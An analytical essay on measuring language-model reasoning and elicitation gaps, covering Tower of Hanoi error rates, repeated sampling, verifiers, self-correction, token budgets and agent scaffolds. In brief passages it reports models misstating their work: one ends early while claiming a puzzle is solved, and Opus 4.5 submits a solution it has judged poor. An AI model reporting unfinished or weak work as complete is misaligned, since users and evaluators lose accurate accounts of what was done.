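Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections. The first was that long solutions don't fit in the output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and one model had stopped partway through, writing that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. The second was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had received zeros on puzzles that can't be solved. Third, Lawsen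 asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen describes as very high accuracy, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the objection about impossible puzzles. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only River Crossing problems with fewer than six pairs and removed Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks.

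Output limits don't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, however. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, but stopping early would not produce the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B without thinking. On seven disks, it got the first 22 moves right, then illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. The puzzle takes 127 moves, but its answer ended after 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved.

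A sudden collapse isn't evidence of a special barrier either. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so under the constant-error model it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 66% of six-disk puzzles would solve 43% with seven disks, 18% with eight and 3% with nine. At 3%, it would often fail all 25 attempts.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random sampling didn't cause the collapse, but a model can still make errors without randomness whenever the most likely token is wrong. The team also found it odd that a model could fail within 50 moves on 12 disks after getting through more than 100 on 10. If a model had a 1% chance of error on each move, 39% of attempts would fail within 50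 moves and 37% would get past 100, whatever the number of disks, so such reversals are unremarkable.

The finding about the supplied algorithm holds for the Tower of Hanoi, and Lawsen's programs help to explain it. The models could already write the algorithm, so pseudocode added nothing new and didn't change their accuracy per move. On table-to-stack problems, by contrast, GPT-4 gained about 50 points from a written method because it hadn't been using one.

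The models' failure to benefit from the supplied pseudocode on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence about whether they can follow instructions. The pseudocode describes a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, rather than a direct recipe, so carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains.

River Crossing fits the constant-error model badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a row on the Tower of Hanoi, but on River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing problems are rare in training data. One of their transcripts suggests that the model may have simply misread the rule. With only two pairs, it wrote that the rule was unclear, then reported a violation where there was none. A clearer prompt might fix this, so the low score on this puzzle is poor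 evidence of a missing capability.

The size of the elicitation gap on the Tower of Hanoi depends on the methods allowed. When the model could only write out moves, the prompts tested produced no gap. The gap at 15 disks is close to 100 points if a scaffold may run code that the model writes. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would reveal nothing about the model's own reasoning. That is a fair reason to exclude tools from a study of reasoning, but it doesn't apply to a user who needs the puzzle solved.

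### Longer calculations in 2026

Newer models can handle much longer problems, but they still fail once the problems get long enough. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models got more than half of multiplication problems right with numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. All the models failed at 15 digits. If both numbers have eight digits, a score above 50% implies an error rate below about 1.1% per one-digit product, compared with nearly 6% for GPT-4 on three-digit numbers in 2023. The comparison is rough because it ignores carrying and adding, and the prompts differed.

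At an error rate of 1.1% per one-digit product, a model would get about 9% of 15-digit multiplication problems right, because each requires 225 such products. The number of steps therefore largely explains failure at that length. The models could add large numbers, where the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It defines workload as the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, and finds that this strongly predicts accuracy. For example, 900 × 40 has a workload of 10 and 983 × 43 has a workload of 25, although the numbers are of similar size.

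The contrast that Stechly and colleagues found between single operations and long expressions also persists in *Beyond Accuracy*. Scores stayed near 100% across types of operation, apart from small dips for weaker models on powers. But accuracy collapsed for every model on expressions longer than 201 tokens, which are necessarily deeply nested or contain long chains of operations.

On puzzles, the claim of a fundamental barrier has held up less well than the measurements it was based on. In the 2026 stacking tests, Gemini 3 Pro built towers of more than 100 blocks, which took at least 200 correct moves in a row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points to two likely reasons. Larger models carried out more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single step, and models that reasoned before answering could carry out much longer tasks in one go.

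## Repeated attempts, self-correction and larger budgets

A model that usually makes an error in a long calculation may still succeed on another try. Under the constant-error model, with a 1% error rate per step, an attempt at a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, so about five independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. For a 1,000-step task, reaching the same chance takes about 53,000 attempts.

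If p is the chance of success on one attempt, solving the coverage formula 1 − (1 − p)^k for k gives the number of attempts needed for a chance q of at least one right answer:

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

The formula applies to a single task, and p differs between tasks, so a benchmark's average score doesn't determine how fast its coverage will grow. Suppose a model averages 10%. If it has a 10% chance on every task, 50 samples will cover 99.5% of the tasks. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, coverage stays at 10% however many samples the tester draws.

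In practice p is unknown, so testers draw N samples per task and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain a correct answer. If one of ten samples is correct, half of the groups of five contain it, so the estimate for k = 5 is 50%. Estimating p as 0.1 and putting that into the formula would give 41%. This shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs:

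| Model and benchmark | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

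Coverage often followed a curve that Brown and colleagues write as c ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite points in the table gives 27% at five samples, close to the measured 29.6%. It reaches only about 70% at 2,500 samples, so each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

The Pythia models' score of zero on CodeContests is fairly good evidence that they lack the capability. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times probably has a success rate below 0.03% on that problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

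Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because the scoring considers only the final answer. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing an answer correctly has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 solutions with correct final answers, and over 90% followed valid steps. But those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, on easier problems.

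### Choosing by vote

High coverage is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer. A majority vote fails to do this when a wrong answer is more common. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is spread over many other answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time. With 100 votes the right answer wins about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 votes it wins less than once in 10,000, even though coverage is practically 100% in both cases.

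Brown and colleagues compared coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, with the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer: a vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem.

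The elicitation gap on these problems depends heavily on which methods are allowed. A perfect verifier would add 57 points to the score from the best of the three methods. Without one, the last 9,900 samples barely improved the score.

### Choosing with an imperfect verifier

Programming tasks usually come with tests, so a user can keep sampling until an answer passes. Let t be the chance that the tests accept a right answer and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

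- The tests accept a right answer, with probability pt.
- The tests accept a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The tests reject the answer, and the user tries again from the same position.

Since a rejection changes nothing, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

however many attempts it took. With p = 0.05, t = 1 and f = 0.05, this comes to about 51%. More attempts do make it likelier that the tests accept something. After 10 attempts the user has a right answer 33% of the time, a wrong one 31% of the time and nothing otherwise. After 50, the figures are 51% and 48%.

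A gain from 5% to 51% is large, but it stops there. The ceiling depends on both the model and the tests. With t = 1, the ceilings are:

| Success rate per attempt | Tests accept 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 33% | 83% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

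Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the accepted programs were less accurate than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let those models match that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. A simpler explanation follows from the formula, in which the ceiling falls as p falls, even if the tests catch the same share of every model's mistakes. Either way, the ceiling depends on both the model and the tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling.

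The experiment also shows a weakness in how Brown and colleagues scored software tasks. They used each benchmark's tests both to select an answer and to decide whether it was correct, so any wrong answer that passed the tests counted as correct. Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

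Across a whole benchmark, accepted answers get less reliable as attempts add up, even though the ceiling for each task is fixed. Stroebl and colleagues explain this by dividing tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they measured a success rate of 87% on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the benchmark, and 13% on the hard ones. The tests accepted every right answer and 25% of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. Most easy tasks are finished after that attempt, so the rate falls to 58% for answers accepted on the second attempt and 42% for those accepted on the third.

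Stopping early can therefore be better even if computation is free. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt in this example makes the expected result worse. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the harm of a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. When the harm was low, the best number varied much more, because false acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models. They found no reason for this difference.

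### Asking the model to correct itself

In self-correction, the model has to do the verifier's work. Suppose a share a of its first answers is right. On review it spoils a share c of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r,

which is an improvement only if r/c is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50% has to repair wrong answers more often than it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 95.5% has to repair them at more than 21 times the rate, so a reviewer that is only fairly good will make a strong model worse.

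Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. In the oracle condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer was correct. The percentages correct were:

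| Model and benchmark | First answer | After review, no feedback | After review, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

Oracle feedback sets c to zero because the model never revises a right answer. The score can then only rise, and earlier papers had reported such gains as evidence of self-correction. But the score can rise without a useful review. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so picking at random among those not yet ruled out would repair half of all wrong answers within two tries, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 repaired.

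Without feedback, every model in Huang and colleagues' study scored lower after reviewing its answers, though some of the drops are too small to mean much. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, a difference of three questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA is real, since it was measured on 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options are often related to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

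The wording of that request makes a large difference. A prompt that told Llama 2 to report any serious problems lowered its GSM8K score to 43.5% after one round, while a prompt that only asked it to verify the answer and explain gave 58.0%. Part of the loss is therefore due to the model's response to a hint that something is wrong. But none of the three prompts raised the score of either model tested.

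Two other reported gains shrank when Huang and colleagues changed the comparison. One came from multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

The other gain came from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. With the original prompts, the first draft scored 53.0% on a constrained writing task and the revision scored 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirements from the feedback prompt into the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Revision had originally helped by supplying requirements missing from the initial prompt, which took more compute than including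 them from the start.

### External checkers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extends the doubts about self-correction to planning and to puzzles such as graph colouring. In graph colouring, the solver colours each point of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. A short program can check the result link by link, much as VAL checks a Blocksworld plan, so a model's failure to check its own answer is easy to detect.

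*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model suggest candidate plans and leaving external programs to check which are acceptable.

In these formulas, f is zero for a complete plan checker because it never accepts an invalid plan, so the success rate equals coverage. A model that finds a valid plan on 5% of its attempts succeeds 92% of the time within 50 attempts. If its chance is one in a million per attempt, it needs a million attempts on average. External checking therefore helps a model with a modest success rate but does little on the tall towers where the success rate is close to zero, unless the checker's feedback also improves the next attempt.

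A checker for classical planning also needs someone to write a formal description of every action. A conventional planner could use the same description to solve the problem directly, as with the PlanBench problems. The proposal is more attractive where checking is easy and no good solver exists.

Checkers are rarely complete outside formal problems. Stroebl and colleagues list a later travel-planning system of this type among those with imperfect verifiers. That system checks plans against predefined constraints, so a trip could meet all of them and still be impossible because of a constraint nobody included.

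### Larger token budgets in 2026

The experiments described so far used models from 2023 and 2024, most of which could not work for long on one problem. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a much larger test of six newer models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six used the same ReAct loop on five benchmarks. Each model did ten runs of every task, five with oracle feedback and five without.

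Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, up to a limit of 999 submissions. A separate model ended the run if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

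To measure the value of the extra budget, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at the upper end of what published evaluations typically allow. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget → full budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
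| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |

Comparing benchmarks by points gained is misleading because their starting budgets were so unequal. TerminalBench gained few points, but its budget grew by only 37%, and its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's. The comparison is rough because McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate TerminalBench's starting budget from a time limit. The published limits for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam also count only output tokens, while the full budgets count both input and output tokens.

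The FrontierMath result comes from 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks per model. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± values. If they are standard deviations across the six models, the models differed greatly, and the average gain is more certain than the ± values suggest. If they are confidence intervals, the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are barely distinguishable from zero.

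A larger budget can't lower a score in this study, because each run is scored on its best submission. The curves therefore wouldn't show any harm from longer reasoning of the kind that Gema and colleagues found.

The plateau measure, which counts a slope below 1 over the last doubling as flat, gives a different ranking from the raw gains. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models were also still improving on a set of 71 hacking challenges, for which the institute already had results with up to 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

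On the smaller benchmarks, the label can depend on a single run. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and five runs per task, one additional success raises the score by 1.7 points. If that success comes in the last doubling, the slope is 5.5 and the curve counts as still growing. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two additional successes in 500 runs are enough for the curve to count as still growing.

The flat curves on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro are also weak evidence about what millions of extra tokens could do, because the models rarely used them. On HealthBench, at least 99.5% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% ended that way and 8% used the whole budget. A scaffold that pushed the models towards new approaches might get more out of the same budget. TerminalBench runs used much more of the budget, and 34% of those without feedback reached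 the limit.

### Why HealthBench is flat in tokens but gains from resubmission

HealthBench scores rose 0.3 points with a budget hundreds of times larger, but 14 points with repeated submission. The budget comparison starts at 16,000 tokens, while the resubmission comparison starts at the model's first answer. HealthBench answers are short, and models made 90% of the resubmission gain within three submissions, so nearly all of that gain must have come within the first 16,000 tokens.

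The two figures also use different scores. HealthBench awards partial credit based on criteria written by doctors, and the budget comparison uses that credit directly. For the resubmission figure, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median of the best scores. A small improvement near that threshold can turn a failure into a success.

The 14-point gain also depends on counting the best submission. Models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, HealthBench scores fell more than those on any other benchmark. A patient who reads the final answer would miss much of the gain. A small pilot suggests that another model could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks by picking out the better answers.

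Some of the gain may come from grading errors. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer, and McFadyen and colleagues compared a sample of its grades with those of two stronger models. Where the stronger models agreed, GPT-4o-mini's errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true when scores are averaged, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

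For example, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass the 0.38 line 37% of the time with errors of this size. With three such answers and independent errors, at least one would pass 75% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because a grader is likely to make similar errors on similar answers. Even so, the 14 points can't all reflect better medical advice.

### With and without oracle feedback

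Repeated submission raised the best score on all five benchmarks, even without oracle feedback:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 → 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 → 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 → 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 → 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 → 13 |

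Feedback clearly made eventual success more likely on only two of the five benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The differences on the other three could be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, newer models benefited less from feedback.

Humanity's Last Exam benefited most, probably because its questions have short answers and the models had no tools. A model that learns an answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, and the runs were largely made up of many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this kind of guessing, but it still works on questions with only a few plausible answers. Without an answer key, a user with a real question would gain at most the 9.3 points, and only if they could recognise the best submission.

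Grading errors explain little of this gain. On a sample of answers to the exam, GPT-4o-mini accepted one wrong answer in 2,186. At that rate, 13 submissions would produce a false success about 0.6% of the time.

The runs without feedback also test self-correction in newer models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models usually kept a correct answer once they had found it, so counting the last submission instead of the best made no difference. Their revisions improved the final result, unlike those of the models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023. But the newer models could also run code between submissions, and seeing a program fail gives a model outside information. On HealthBench, where they had only their own judgement to rely on, they still tended to abandon good answers.

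### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can also divide a fixed budget among separate runs. Later submissions in a single run follow from earlier ones, while a new run starts without the old mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
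|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The right-hand column shows coverage, so a user would need a verifier to benefit from it. Half of the runs also included oracle feedback. The HealthBench figure is again the best of many noisy scores.

Separate runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where each attempt uses few tokens. On HealthBench, ten runs began to outperform one at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only above 23 million, because a run can't succeed if it stops before the model has understood the code. A tester who splits a small budget across several runs on such a task may conclude that repeated sampling adds nothing, when in fact every attempt was too short.

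Newer models tended to gain less from separate runs, apparently because they made better use of a single long run. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse there with ten short runs than with one long run, but with 12 tasks these differences could easily be due to chance.

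## Agent loops and multi-agent scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in the same loop and varied the budget and the feedback. A tester can also keep the model fixed and change the loop, for example by having several copies of the model work together. A better scaffold might bring out abilities that don't show in a simple loop.

### Three designs, step by step

ReAct, the simplest common design, works like this:

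1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as running a command.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the action and its result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

A model fixing a bug can therefore base its next change on the error message from its last one.

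METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, developed the Triframe scaffold for its own evaluations. Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

This is repeated sampling with a verifier, applied to single actions instead of whole answers. Suppose an actor proposes a harmful action 5% of the time. With three actors whose mistakes are independent, all three proposals are harmful in one case in 8,000. If the raters always pick a good proposal when there is one, the error rate per action falls to one in 8,000, and the model can complete much longer tasks. If the raters can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the error rate stays at 5%. The same model fills all the roles, so the actors probably share many of their mistakes, and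 the raters may overlook them too.

An orchestrator splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent, reads the sub-agents' reports and combines them. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own record, so several can search at once without reading through each other's work. But the orchestrator receives only the reports, so it lacks any important detail that a sub-agent leaves out.

Commercial coding agents use the same parts. OpenAI's Codex is close to ReAct, while Anthropic's Claude Code has a main loop that can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. Their prompts are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

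### Small differences between working loops

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, and measured the time horizon in each case. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR checked how easily chance could change the ranking by drawing bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the test results with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is ahead, not the size of its lead. A figure near 50% could mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test is too noisy to show which is better. METR concludes only that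 the developers' scaffolds don't make a huge difference.

A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result for Claude Code. Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

Some features of Claude Code and Codex that should have helped may have caused failures. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. People mostly use both products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's tasks run unattended.

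METR's scaffolds also had a small advantage, because each commercial product was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ICML 2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

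With 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. An eight-point difference is only four tasks, and if two scaffolds disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±12 points. The scaffolds did affect how the models failed. Runs in Goose mostly failed through bad reasoning, while those in OpenCode tended to sit idle or run out of time. The same patterns appeared with both models, so the scaffolds probably caused them.

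All of these tests compare one working loop with another. They don't measure how much having any loop improves on a direct answer, where the model can't run commands.

### What a share of the variance means

The lowest published estimate of the importance of scaffolds comes from scientific tasks. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks were workflows with a known path to the result, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution.

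One study used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two scaffolds, ReAct and one in which the model requested its tools in a structured format. It measured each model's knowledge and reasoning ability with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model of success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the combination of domain and task scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

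These shares depend on which models and scaffolds were tested. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70% on average, and one scaffold scores four points higher than another with each model. The variance is 267 between models and 4 between scaffolds, so the scaffold's share is 1.5%. If the models instead score 48%, 50% and 52%, the same four-point advantage accounts for 60% of the variance.

The study's design favoured a low share for the scaffold, because both scaffolds were single loops and the models were very unequal. On the ion task, the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart in reasoning ability, and in two domains, two of the three models effectively lacked the necessary knowledge. The scaffold's 1.5% share is therefore good evidence that these two loops were nearly interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about scaffolds in general.

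Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more informative about untapped ability. They inserted steps from an earlier run into the agent's record before it started. A few good steps should help a model that can do a task but tends to begin badly. On a machine-learning workflow task, one or two successful steps raised scores above the baseline. In spectroscopy, ion identification and chemical synthesis planning, agents improved only when given all but the last one or two steps of a successful run.

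An almost complete record contains most of the solution, so the gain at that point is weak evidence of hidden ability. The lack of an earlier gain suggests that these models had trouble with the reasoning itself. Alternatively, the first steps may have been routine measurements that the agent would have made anyway, in which case supplying them added nothing.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't stop the agents from ignoring evidence and leaving hypotheses untested. Two similar loops are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and a scaffold can change how an agent searches for solutions. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose 10,000 training examples for a model that handles images and text. After each attempt, a fixed program trained and scored the model, and the agent could then try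 again.

With only a description of the task, the agents did about as well as published selection methods, but they kept adjusting one idea. In one run of ten attempts, Claude Code tried a new type of strategy only twice and spent most of the other attempts changing how many examples came from each source. Giving the agents a list of strategies and access to summaries of research papers did not change this. When the scaffold required every attempt to cite an earlier method, implement it and adapt it, the agents tried new types of strategy and got their best result. The winning strategy picked examples on which the model made large errors and filtered out those likely to be noise.

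The improvement came from making the agent use the papers, since access alone wasn't enough. This is an elicitation gap with the weights fixed, though on a different kind of task from the chemistry problems. The agents also received a score after every attempt, which scientists working on an open question usually don't get.

### When several agents do worse than one

Adding agents can also lower scores considerably. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5:

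- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs sub-agents and combines their results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds and try to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the sub-agents exchange messages.

The average percentages of tasks solved, some of them worked out from published relative changes, were:

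| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

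Decentralised teams scored somewhat higher than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team scored more than 20 points below a single agent, with decentralised teams at 33.2% and hybrid teams at 34.6%.

The transcripts suggest why. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs did not need their own agents, because looking up a recipe is immediate and every agent can see the inventory. The remaining steps depend on one another, so splitting them between agents saves no time and adds messages to write and read.

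Financial analysis is different because sub-agents can work on its parts separately. One can read news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and often searched too narrowly.

Kim and colleagues also blame the fixed token budget, since messages between agents leave fewer tokens for reasoning. They describe the budgets as equal, but their efficiency figures imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. The two had nearly the same average success rate, yet the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Each agent in the team may still have had few tokens for reasoning, but on PlanCraft the needless division of the work seems a better explanation.

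The results for independent agents are weak evidence about repeated sampling, because Kim's system joined the outputs without choosing between them, so one good answer could easily be lost among several bad ones. The paper also estimates that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, but this figure measures extra work in the transcripts. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

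Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, but the averages fit this only partly. On the office tasks, a single agent solved 62.9%, yet decentralised teams still scored 3.5 points higher. On the command-line tasks, a single agent solved only 34.4%, but the centralised team did worse.

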